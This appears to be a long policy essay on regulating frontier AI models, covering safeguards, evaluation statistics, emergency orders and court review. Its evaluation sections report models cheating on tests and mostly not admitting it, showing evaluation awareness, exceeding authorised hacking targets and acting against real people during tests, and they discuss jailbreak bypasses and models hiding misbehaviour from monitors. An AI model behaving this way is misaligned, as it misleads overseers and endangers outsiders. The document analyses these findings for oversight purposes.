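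The notice is short, but the developer can check almost every sentence in it. The developer might rerun the test in paragraph 3, or argue that the testers in paragraph 4 used better forgeries than a gang could obtain. It could also offer to disable the model's ability to work on industrial control programs until September, an option the regulator hasn't considered. The regulator would then have to consider the offer, but that omission alone would not make its original notice defective.

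Paragraph 8 gives the developer a target but doesn't tell it how to build the filter.

### Downloadable weights

Most mitigations are unavailable if the developer wants to publish the model's weights, because filters, identity checks and monitoring work only on the developer's own servers.

Staged access can also fail because one recipient can give the weights to everybody. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. A small group with excellent security might prevent a leak, but an ordinary programme for hundreds of researchers probably wouldn't.

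The developer can still change the model before releasing it. Users can undo refusal training, but removing dangerous material from the original training data is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of a model's training data. The filtered model resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge over 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text). But it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, and a well-funded group could train it for longer.

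The regulator could also allow the developer to offer the model only as a hosted service, or delay publication until defenders have prepared. The only remaining option is to refuse release. A regulator can therefore explain more easily why no milder measure would be enough for downloadable weights than for a hosted service. In the water-plant case, it could reject the first few measures in a sentence, because the developer couldn't enforce them. It would still need to say why a hosted service wouldn't meet the needs of the people who want the weights, or why the danger outweighs those needs. For example, a hospital that can't send patients' records to an outside company may be unable to use a hosted service.

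### Does this make the regulator the developer's safety engineer?

Critics argue that a regulator should judge safeguards, not design them. The developer knows how its model works, what a filter would cost and which customers would leave. Officials who have had the model for three weeks know much less, and a small agency could spend all its time designing products for rich companies. The EU's procedure avoids this by leaving it to the developer to offer commitments.

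If officials specify a filter and it fails, the developer can deny responsibility by saying it built what they asked for, and the officials may be slow to admit that their design was bad. Even a suggestion can have this effect if the developer thinks following it is the quickest way to get permission.

These are good reasons not to make the regulator design safeguards or prove that every conceivable one would fail, but much weaker reasons to let it ignore the safeguards the developer has offered. Testing a filter is different from building one, and a regulator that can't test filters is in a poor position to judge whether a model is safe to release.

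A regulator can usually describe the result it wants and leave the engineering to the developer, as in paragraph 8 of the notice. A developer may tune its filter to pass a known test, but the regulator can reduce this problem by testing with new requests each time. If the regulator can't say what result would be enough, it should say so, as the FDA's "when possible" wording allows.

A developer could abuse the duty by offering one weak safeguard after another and demanding a written answer to each. This would matter most in an order regime, where the model might stay on sale while the regulator responds. The law could require the developer to make all its offers by a fixed date, and let the regulator reject repeated offers in one sentence.

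If officials have no duty to consider mitigations, they have little reason to look for something between approval and a ban, such as the new classifier that Fable 5 eventually returned with. A duty to suggest solutions where practical would also help smaller developers more than large ones, since a company with five safety researchers is less likely than one with hundreds to guess what would satisfy the regulator.

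## What can test results establish about a model's danger?

The notice in the water-plant case relied on invented tests with clear results. Real tests are messier. Evaluators often have only a few attempts to go on, they work in artificial conditions, and they may disagree about how to score what they see. Each kind of evidence also supports only part of a threat pathway:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
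|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What the model can do | Whether anyone would use it that way, and how well the target would resist |
| Trial with human participants | Whether a certain kind of person gets further with the model than without it | Whether that person could manage the remaining steps |
| Safeguard test | Whether an attacker can get the model's help despite its protections | Whether that help is worth having |
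| Incident record | That something like the feared harm has happened | How often it happens, and whether this model would cause it |
| Independent review of a developer's risk report | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions | Anything the reviewer could not see or publish |

A regulator that wants to establish a whole pathway has to combine several of these, because capability tests alone would not show whether a filter works, no matter how many it runs.

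### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026, Britain's AISI had Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

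Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65%. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions had the same underlying success rate, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

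Larger tests distinguish between models much better. Irregular, a commercial evaluator that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The confidence intervals for the two success rates are about 32% to 45% and 11% to 20%, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

The width of the interval hardly matters if the legal question is whether a model can carry out such an attack, because one genuine success is enough to show that it can. And even if the true success rate were only 7%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But if the legal question is how likely an attack is to succeed, a range from 7% to 65% is nearly useless.

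The simulation also left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, so the test doesn't show that the model could have broken in. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff, and the attacker might never get to make the other nine. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them.

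AISI has since built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run with their safeguards switched off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The confidence interval for 12 out of 12 is 74% to 100%, which leaves much less doubt about the success rate.

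There is still some doubt about what the models succeeded at. A misconfigured router let them reach protected systems more easily than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because the error was present in every run. Nobody was defending the network this time either. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But he also thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

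### A trial that showed neither danger nor safety

A capability test does not show what a person could do with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

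Of the 77 novices with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The result doesn't establish whether the models were dangerous or safe. The group with AI did slightly worse, but the ratio of the two rates, 0.79, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the novices' chances of completing the tasks by about three quarters or more than doubled them.

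The trial was inconclusive because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%. A regulator that only had to show that AI probably helps novices could cite the 86% figure, but it would be fairly weak evidence, because the researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial and because "some benefit" could be tiny. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

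The wording of the law could decide the case. These models would pass under the 10-point limit from the invented trial with 40 volunteers, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. If the law instead prohibited a doubling of the success rate, the results would not show whether the models pass. The rules differ here because so few people succeeded in either group. A rise from 6.6% to 13.2% is less than 7 points, but it would mean twice as many people could do the work.

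The participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which were about a year and a half old by December 2026. If the trial had found a large effect, a regulator could reasonably have assumed that newer models would help at least as much, but the lack of a clear effect is much weaker evidence about newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The work was also easier than it would be in reality, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

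### One model, three time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, often summarises a model's ability as its "50% time horizon". It measures how long various software tasks take skilled people, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers:

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
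|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, it found ways to see information about the hidden answers.

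If a law blocked models with a time horizon above 40 hours, the rule for scoring cheating would decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol could be released. The right rule depends on what the regulator fears. If it fears that a model could take over AI research from people, METR's usual method makes sense, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. If it fears that a model will evade restrictions, the cheating is itself evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol is not unusual in cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most of them didn't admit it when asked.

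Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of the 228 tasks designed to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores OpenAI had shared. This seems a sensible judgement, but a regulator that relied on it in court would have to defend the experts' reasoning rather than simply point to a measurement.

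METR has since added longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

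Suppose testers make *n* attempts to get something dangerous out of a model and never succeed. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of no successes would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that the results can't rule out with 95% confidence, which for large *n* is about 3/*n*:

| Attempts without a success | The true rate could be as high as |
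|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to common safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 entries. A model that refused them all might still answer about one in 174 similar requests. If people sent it a million such requests, it could give more than 5,000 harmful answers.

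A test that finds no failures can be quite strong evidence against a common failure. A model that answers 1% of harmful requests would refuse every request in a 520-request test only about once in 200 tests. Kaur argues that existing tests are adequate for frequent harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. But test designers often write many variations on one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Kaur shows that with 25 variations of each request and a modest correlation between them, 520 requests provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. The bound then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

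The testers may also have failed to draw out everything the model can do, which specialists call incomplete elicitation. In the April network simulation, AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview's scores were still rising. In a second simulation, which included industrial control equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure gave little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. A later version of the model solved that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

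A model's test score also depends on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with a neutral set-up and 99.9% with one that OpenAI had tailored to it, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. An attacker has no reason to choose a neutral set-up, so a test that uses one may understate the danger.

The model may also have recognised the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test of whether models exceed their authorised targets, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent tests did find GPT-6 Astra going beyond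 its assigned scope.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report cheating, it would probably notice more serious problems too. But if future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. If tests of behaviour were the only evidence, a developer could fairly complain that no result would help it, since bad behaviour would count against its model and good behaviour would look suspicious. METR argues that evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems, so that they can check whether training has taught the model to evade monitoring.

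### Why a broken safeguard is not yet a harm

Even if a test shows that an attacker can get an answer the developer meant to withhold, the regulator still has to show that the answer is useful, that the attacker could act on it, and that he couldn't easily get it elsewhere. The last point is the main dispute about the Fable 5 bypass.

Testers can bypass almost any model's safeguards with enough effort, so a successful bypass may not distinguish a dangerous model from an acceptable one. Suppose one model in ten is too dangerous to release, and a team of testers can bypass the safeguards of 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. If the team succeeds against a new model, the chance that it is dangerous rises only from 10% to 10.5%. If the team's method worked on only 10% of acceptable models, a success would raise the chance to 50%. Kaur therefore wants testers to report how often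 their methods succeed against both kinds of model, though it is hard to find a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

Refusal rates have a similar weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for prohibited hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through, but OpenAI also monitors use and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The refusal rate doesn't show how often an attacker would get past all these safeguards, or what he would gain.

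A broken safeguard is much more serious if a capability test has already shown that the model can do something dangerous that other available models can't. The bypass may then be the remaining evidence needed to show that the model is dangerous, particularly if it is easy to repeat. A regulator could reasonably act on the two results together before anyone has been hurt.

### What incidents add

An incident can show that a danger extends beyond simulations. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the agents as Anthropic and OpenAI models. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it.

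This is good evidence that such models can exceed their instructions and affect outsiders. It is weaker evidence about a public release, because AISI had assigned the agents hacking tasks, which most customers never assign. A regulator also needs to know how many runs passed without trouble. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the number of runs involved as small.

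AISI paused its riskiest tests and has since tightened its controls on internet access. Tighter controls protect the public but can make tests less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the results don't show what the models would have done with outside tools.

Attacks by criminals or foreign governments come closer to the harm that regulators usually fear. AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). To cite one of these attacks as evidence against a particular model, a regulator would have to show that the attackers used that model or one very like it, and that it made a difference to the attack.

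### Can a reviewer be independent if the developer must approve the report?

A developer's risk report combines test results, descriptions of safeguards and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside reviewer can find mistakes in the developer's account of the steps by which the model could lead to harm. Some current proposals would require this kind of audit.

For METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version of the model without safeguards, access to its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, under similar terms.

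METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review, which it understood to be a check for confidential information. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The published findings were unflattering, which suggests that OpenAI did not use this right to suppress bad news in this case.

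A court would still have reason to give less weight to a favourable report published on these terms. If a reviewer publishes no serious concerns, outsiders can't tell whether it found none or couldn't disclose them. A critical report that the developer has approved is more convincing, because the developer had the motive and the opportunity to suppress it.

### What would make the evidence more valuable

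Regulators could fix the threshold and the scoring rules before anyone sees the results. If METR's usual treatment of cheating were part of the law, neither side could choose the time horizon it preferred. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before their trial began. Otherwise, someone who wanted a dramatic headline could have made the cell culture task the main outcome after seeing the results. Among people who attended almost every session, 80% of those with AI completed that task and 63% of those without AI did, a statistically significant difference. When researchers can choose among many outcomes, one will often look significant by chance.

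The number of requests in a test should depend on the harm, including how often a dangerous model would cause it. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as not, and considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If a dangerous model would give a harmful answer to one request in 100, and an acceptable model half as often, Kaur calculates that about 900 requests with no harmful answers would justify release. If the dangerous model's rate were one in 10,000, and the acceptable model's still half that, the regulator would need about 92,000.

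More attempts would also reduce the uncertainty. If Mythos Preview had succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the interval would run from 21% to 40%. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run in Zero Energy cost $168, so 100 would cost about $17,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. Trials with people are far more expensive. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for the customary 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

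Repeating a test doesn't correct a flaw in its design, such as AISI's misconfigured router. Ideally, a second team would build its own version of the test, have access to the model with and without its safeguards, and publish its conclusions without needing the developer's approval.

Producing this evidence takes time. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. Evaluators in the voluntary 30-day American review can run existing tests, but they can't complete a trial that long. They could start earlier, with an unfinished version of the model. But AISI found that its estimates can change considerably when it tests a later version of the same model, so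 evaluators would need to repeat the most important tests on the version the developer plans to release.

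## How much less must be shown in an emergency?

AISI took five months to build its hardest hacking test, but a regulator that learns of a dangerous flaw on Friday may have to decide by Monday. Safety law usually lets the regulator act on weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need, and before hearing from the company. In return, the regulator must give reasons, limit how long the order lasts and let someone review it quickly.

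A regulator can justify a short order on weaker evidence only if it uses the time to learn more about the risk. The short length isn't enough by itself, because a short order does less damage if it's wrong but also prevents less harm if it's right. For the hosted model that would bring $4 billion of benefits a year, a two-week order costs about $150 million and removes only two weeks of risk.

Four American powers follow this pattern, at least in part:

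| Order | Trigger | Reasons | First review | Automatic end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear order with immediate effect | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was wilful | In the order | An NRC hearing officer, generally within 15 days | None |
| Emergency order on an aviation certificate | A safety emergency | Before the FAA acts | A separate safety board, within 5 days of a request | None |
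| Clinical hold on a drug trial | Unreasonable and significant risk to participants, or too little information to assess the risk | Briefly at once, in writing within 30 days | The FDA, within 30 days of a complete response | None |
| Suspension of an approved drug | An imminent hazard to public health | "Prompt notice" | An expedited hearing | None |

### Nuclear orders and "mere suspicion"

A company that receives an order from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can normally contest it before it takes effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, the NRC can make an order effective immediately "for stated reasons". The company may then ask a hearing officer to set aside the immediate effect, on the ground that the order is based on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence.

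The company must first challenge the order's immediate effectiveness, giving specific reasons and sworn statements or other evidence. The NRC's staff then have five days to respond, and they must persuade the officer that the order is based on adequate evidence. This is a fairly low standard. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) quotes an earlier ruling that the evidence must be "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant)", so the staff need not show that the danger is more likely than not.

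The NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990) compares the standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The staff need reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a cautious person to think the order is necessary. A sworn statement from a knowledgeable official can be enough, even without first-hand knowledge. A sentence about "unacceptable cybersecurity risk" would not meet this standard, but the invented trial with 40 volunteers probably would, although it fell well short of proof at 95% confidence.

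The order stays in force during the challenge, and the officer cannot pause it. If the officer rules for the company, the ruling has no effect until the NRC's commissioners have considered it.

A quick review also helps only those who ask for it. In January 2006, the NRC barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, from the industry for five years with immediate effect, alleging that he had knowingly helped to submit false information. Geisen never challenged the immediate effect, and a jury convicted him in a parallel criminal case. But in August 2009, after he had served more than three and a half years of the ban, an NRC board set it aside because the staff hadn't proved that he knew the information was false.

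### Aviation: a separate check on urgency

The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificates of pilots, airlines and manufacturers. Under section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, it must first tell the holder its reasons and, except in an emergency, give the holder a chance to answer. In an emergency, the holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, to review whether the emergency is real. If the board finds that it isn't, the order is on hold during the appeal, according to the U.S. Code (2020). The board must finish the full appeal within 60 days, as PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §44709* summarises.

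Congress added the five-day review in 2000. Pilots' groups and airlines had supported it as a way "to provide due process to certificate holders where now none exists", according to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*.

The NTSB can decide that a case isn't urgent without deciding whether the FAA is right about the danger. The same distinction would be useful for AI, because a regulator might be right that a model's filter is weak but wrong that the problem is too urgent to give the developer a week to respond. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic had no independent reviewer to ask about either point.

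### Drugs in trials and drugs on sale

The FDA can stop a drug trial without proving that it is unsafe. According to its *Clinical Hold Decision*, the agency uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a trial avoids unreasonable risk. It can also stop a trial if the investigators are unqualified or their information about the drug is misleading. An official can impose the hold by telephone.

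Before imposing a hold, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. According to FDA guidance, most potential holds can be resolved this way, particularly those about poor monitoring of patients. If the company contests a hold, it asks the FDA itself to reconsider.

Only a much more senior official, the health secretary (or an acting secretary), can suspend an approved drug, and the secretary can't delegate that power under the drug law reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938). The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* defines an imminent hazard as one that needs correcting at once and shouldn't continue during a hearing. No one has to have been injured yet, and the FDA considers how many injuries it expects and how severe and lasting they would be.

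Health secretaries have very rarely used this power. Joseph Califano did so in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. He still gave patients about 90 days to change treatment, because stopping a diabetes drug suddenly is also dangerous.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Less than five months earlier, a Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189. China grounded the model on March 11, and the European Union and Britain followed on March 12.

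The FAA refused to join them. On March 12, it said that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that other authorities had not provided data that would warrant action (Australian Aviation, 2019). On March 13, Canada acted on satellite tracking data that suggested similarities between the two flights. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, said the data weren't conclusive but that "we feel that that threshold has been crossed", according to GeekWire. The FAA grounded the aircraft hours later, according to Miller and Gillies in *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes*.

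The FAA had received two new pieces of evidence: information from the wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, and refined satellite data on its flight path. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), said only that these showed "some similarities" that warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". The FAA didn't claim to know the cause, or even to know that there was a shared one.

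Other countries had acted mainly because two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off. Suppose modern airliners have one fatal crash in every 3 million flights, and that the MAX had made about 650,000 flights. At that crash rate, the chance of two or more fatal crashes would be only about 2%. With dozens of aircraft types in service, one of them could still have two such crashes by chance, so this wouldn't prove a design fault. But it is a good reason to ground the aircraft for a week and examine the wreckage.

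The FAA also had more reason than other regulators to be suspicious. After the Lion Air crash, it had told pilots how to respond if a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its nose down. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, an estimate that a House committee revealed a year later. The second crash suggested that the instructions to pilots hadn't been enough. The FAA seems to have wanted evidence linking the crashes before it would impose even a temporary grounding, which in effect put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop the flights.

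The order limited disruption by letting aircraft in the air finish their flights and letting the FAA permit flights without passengers for repairs and testing. But it had no expiry date, and it lasted 20 months, until the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) replaced it with a directive that required each existing aircraft to be corrected before it flew again. The fast NTSB review was not available because the FAA had used a general emergency power instead of its power over certificates. Opponents could have challenged the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but Boeing supported the grounding, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets in the US*.

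### Three situations for an AI model

If a developer hasn't released a model, a mistaken order delays the launch but doesn't take a service away from anyone. The public can't yet misuse the model, so the regulator can usually hear from the developer before issuing an order. Skipping that step is particularly hard to justify if the regulator has already had the model for a 30-day review. The main exception is internal deployment, because an AI agent running inside the company can attack other companies' computers before the model is released.

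A model in public use can cause harm quickly. In the water-plant example, each successful break-in took less than three hours. But a mistaken order also does the most immediate damage at this stage, because businesses and security teams may depend on the model. The regulator should therefore look for an order that limits disruption, as a grounding order does when it lets aircraft land first. It could order the developer to disable hacking help within hours and leave the rest of the service running, or give hospitals a few days to switch to another model. The 90 minutes that officials gave Anthropic left little time to design such an order.

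An emergency order is useful only before the developer publishes the weights, so when publication is imminent, much weaker evidence should be enough for a short delay.

Suppose a two-week test will reveal for certain whether the $4 billion model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with that ability has a 3% chance per year of causing a $1 trillion epidemic. If the developer hosts the model, the regulator can let people use it during the test and withdraw it if it fails. Delaying release until the test ends would prevent only two weeks of risk, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 13%. If the developer publishes the weights, the regulator can't withdraw the model after a bad result, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance exceeds about 0.6%, even counting only the first year of risk.

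A regulator that put the chance at 5% should therefore let the hosted service launch but delay releasing the weights until the test is finished. The 13% figure would be lower if attackers rushed to use the model before it was withdrawn, or if withdrawing it would badly disrupt users. The regulator also needs advance notice, because a developer can publish weights without warning.

### When a delay becomes a refusal

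None of the four kinds of order in the table expires by itself. The safeguards against a bad order are stated reasons and review, and these can fail. If the FDA misses its 30-day deadline to answer a company, the trial still can't resume. Once a trial has been on hold for a year, the FDA may make the company's file inactive, and after five inactive years it may propose to terminate the file, according to the eCFR. A company can therefore lose its trial for good without the FDA finding that the drug was dangerous.

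Open-ended conditions have a similar effect. The NRC wrote that one set of security requirements for shipments of spent nuclear fuel would last until the agency announced "a significant change in the threat environment" or decided that other changes were needed. A company can do very little to bring about either.

Some laws limit how long an emergency measure can last. The FDA's *Administrative Detention of Food for Human or Animal Consumption* (2004) let officials hold food on "credible evidence or information" that it threatened serious harm, but the statute capped the detention at 30 days. American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days. A judge can extend it once, for up to 14 more days unless the other side agrees to a longer extension, and must record the reasons.

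Expiry matters more for AI than for most products because models age so quickly. Suppose the monthly value of a new model halves every four months as rivals catch up. A delay then costs the developer this much of the model's total value:

| Length of the delay | Share of the value lost |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8% |
| 1 month | 16% |
| 3 months | 41% |
| 6 months | 65% |
| 1 year | 88% |

A regulator that renewed a 30-day order five times would destroy almost two thirds of the value without formally refusing the release. The public would lose less if it could use a rival model. The developer would have little reason to sue, because the model might be obsolete before a court ruled.

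A sensible rule would let the regulator renew an order only if it had learned something new, or if a test named in the first order was still running and had a completion date. After perhaps 90 days in total, the regulator would have to meet the full standard for a refusal. These requirements shouldn't be hard to meet when the danger is real. The FAA, for example, could easily have justified renewing its grounding of the 737 MAX. Less than four weeks after the grounding, Ethiopian investigators published a preliminary report, and Boeing acknowledged that false sensor data had activated the same flight-control system in both crashes.

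The developer might try to outlast the delay by withholding the model or its test records. The law could pause the time limit until the developer supplied what the regulator had requested in the first order. Later requests shouldn't pause it, or the regulator could extend the delay indefinitely by asking new questions.

A deadline is riskier when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because a regulator that misses it for lack of staff can't undo the release. Legislators could let a hosted service launch when the order expires but bar publication of the weights until the regulator has made a full decision. The developer would then need a way to force that decision, such as a court order setting a date, because otherwise the regulator could block publication indefinitely by doing nothing.

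## Can the reasons stay secret, and how closely will a court check them?

A developer that sues to end a delay needs to know why the regulator imposed it, and so does the judge. American and EU law both impose a general duty to give reasons, which applies even if the law on a particular product doesn't mention it. But governments can keep some of their evidence secret, and judges often defer to officials on technical questions and national security.

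### The duty to explain

Under section 555(e) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, a federal agency that denies a written application must promptly tell the applicant and give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". It can omit the statement only if it is affirming an earlier denial or the grounds are obvious. In *Tourus Records v. DEA* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had given a conclusion rather than a reason when its letter told a company only that it had not adequately supported its claim. The company still lost, because officials had explained their reasoning in internal memos at the time.

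Section 558(c) gives more protection to a company that already holds a licence. Before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw the licence, it must describe in writing the facts that might justify withdrawal and give the company a chance to comply with the rules. It can skip both steps if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. If frontier models needed approval and someone found a jailbreak in an approved one, the developer would normally get a chance to fix it before the regulator started proceedings. If the jailbreak was serious, the regulator could probably skip these steps on safety grounds.

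In an order regime, section 558(c) doesn't protect the developer, because the developer never needed a licence. Neither section applied to the Fable 5 order, because Congress exempted export controls from both.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. The reasons must be clear enough for the company to decide whether to sue and for the court to review the decision. If they aren't, the court can annul the decision without considering whether the danger was real. If the Commission withdrew a model, it would have to meet both this requirement and the product safety rule on "exact grounds".

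### How American courts review the evidence

A judge reviewing a federal agency's decision usually asks whether it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Two years earlier, the road safety agency had scrapped a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that carmakers would mostly fit automatic belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. All nine justices found the decision arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

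Under the test, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted it in Anthropic's supply-chain case, an agency can fail in four ways. For an AI regulator, they might look like this:

- it relies on a factor Congress did not want it to consider, such as the developer's criticism of the government;
- it ignores an important aspect of the problem, such as the filter on the public version of the model;
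- it gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, such as claiming that the trial with 40 volunteers proved the model dangerous;
- it reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion.

The regulator doesn't have to convince the judge that the model is dangerous. It could admit that the trial is uncertain, point out that the best estimate is above the legal limit, and explain why the filter isn't enough. A judge would probably uphold that decision if the law let the regulator act on a probable risk. But officials need to give these reasons when they decide, because courts generally won't accept reasons that government lawyers think of later.

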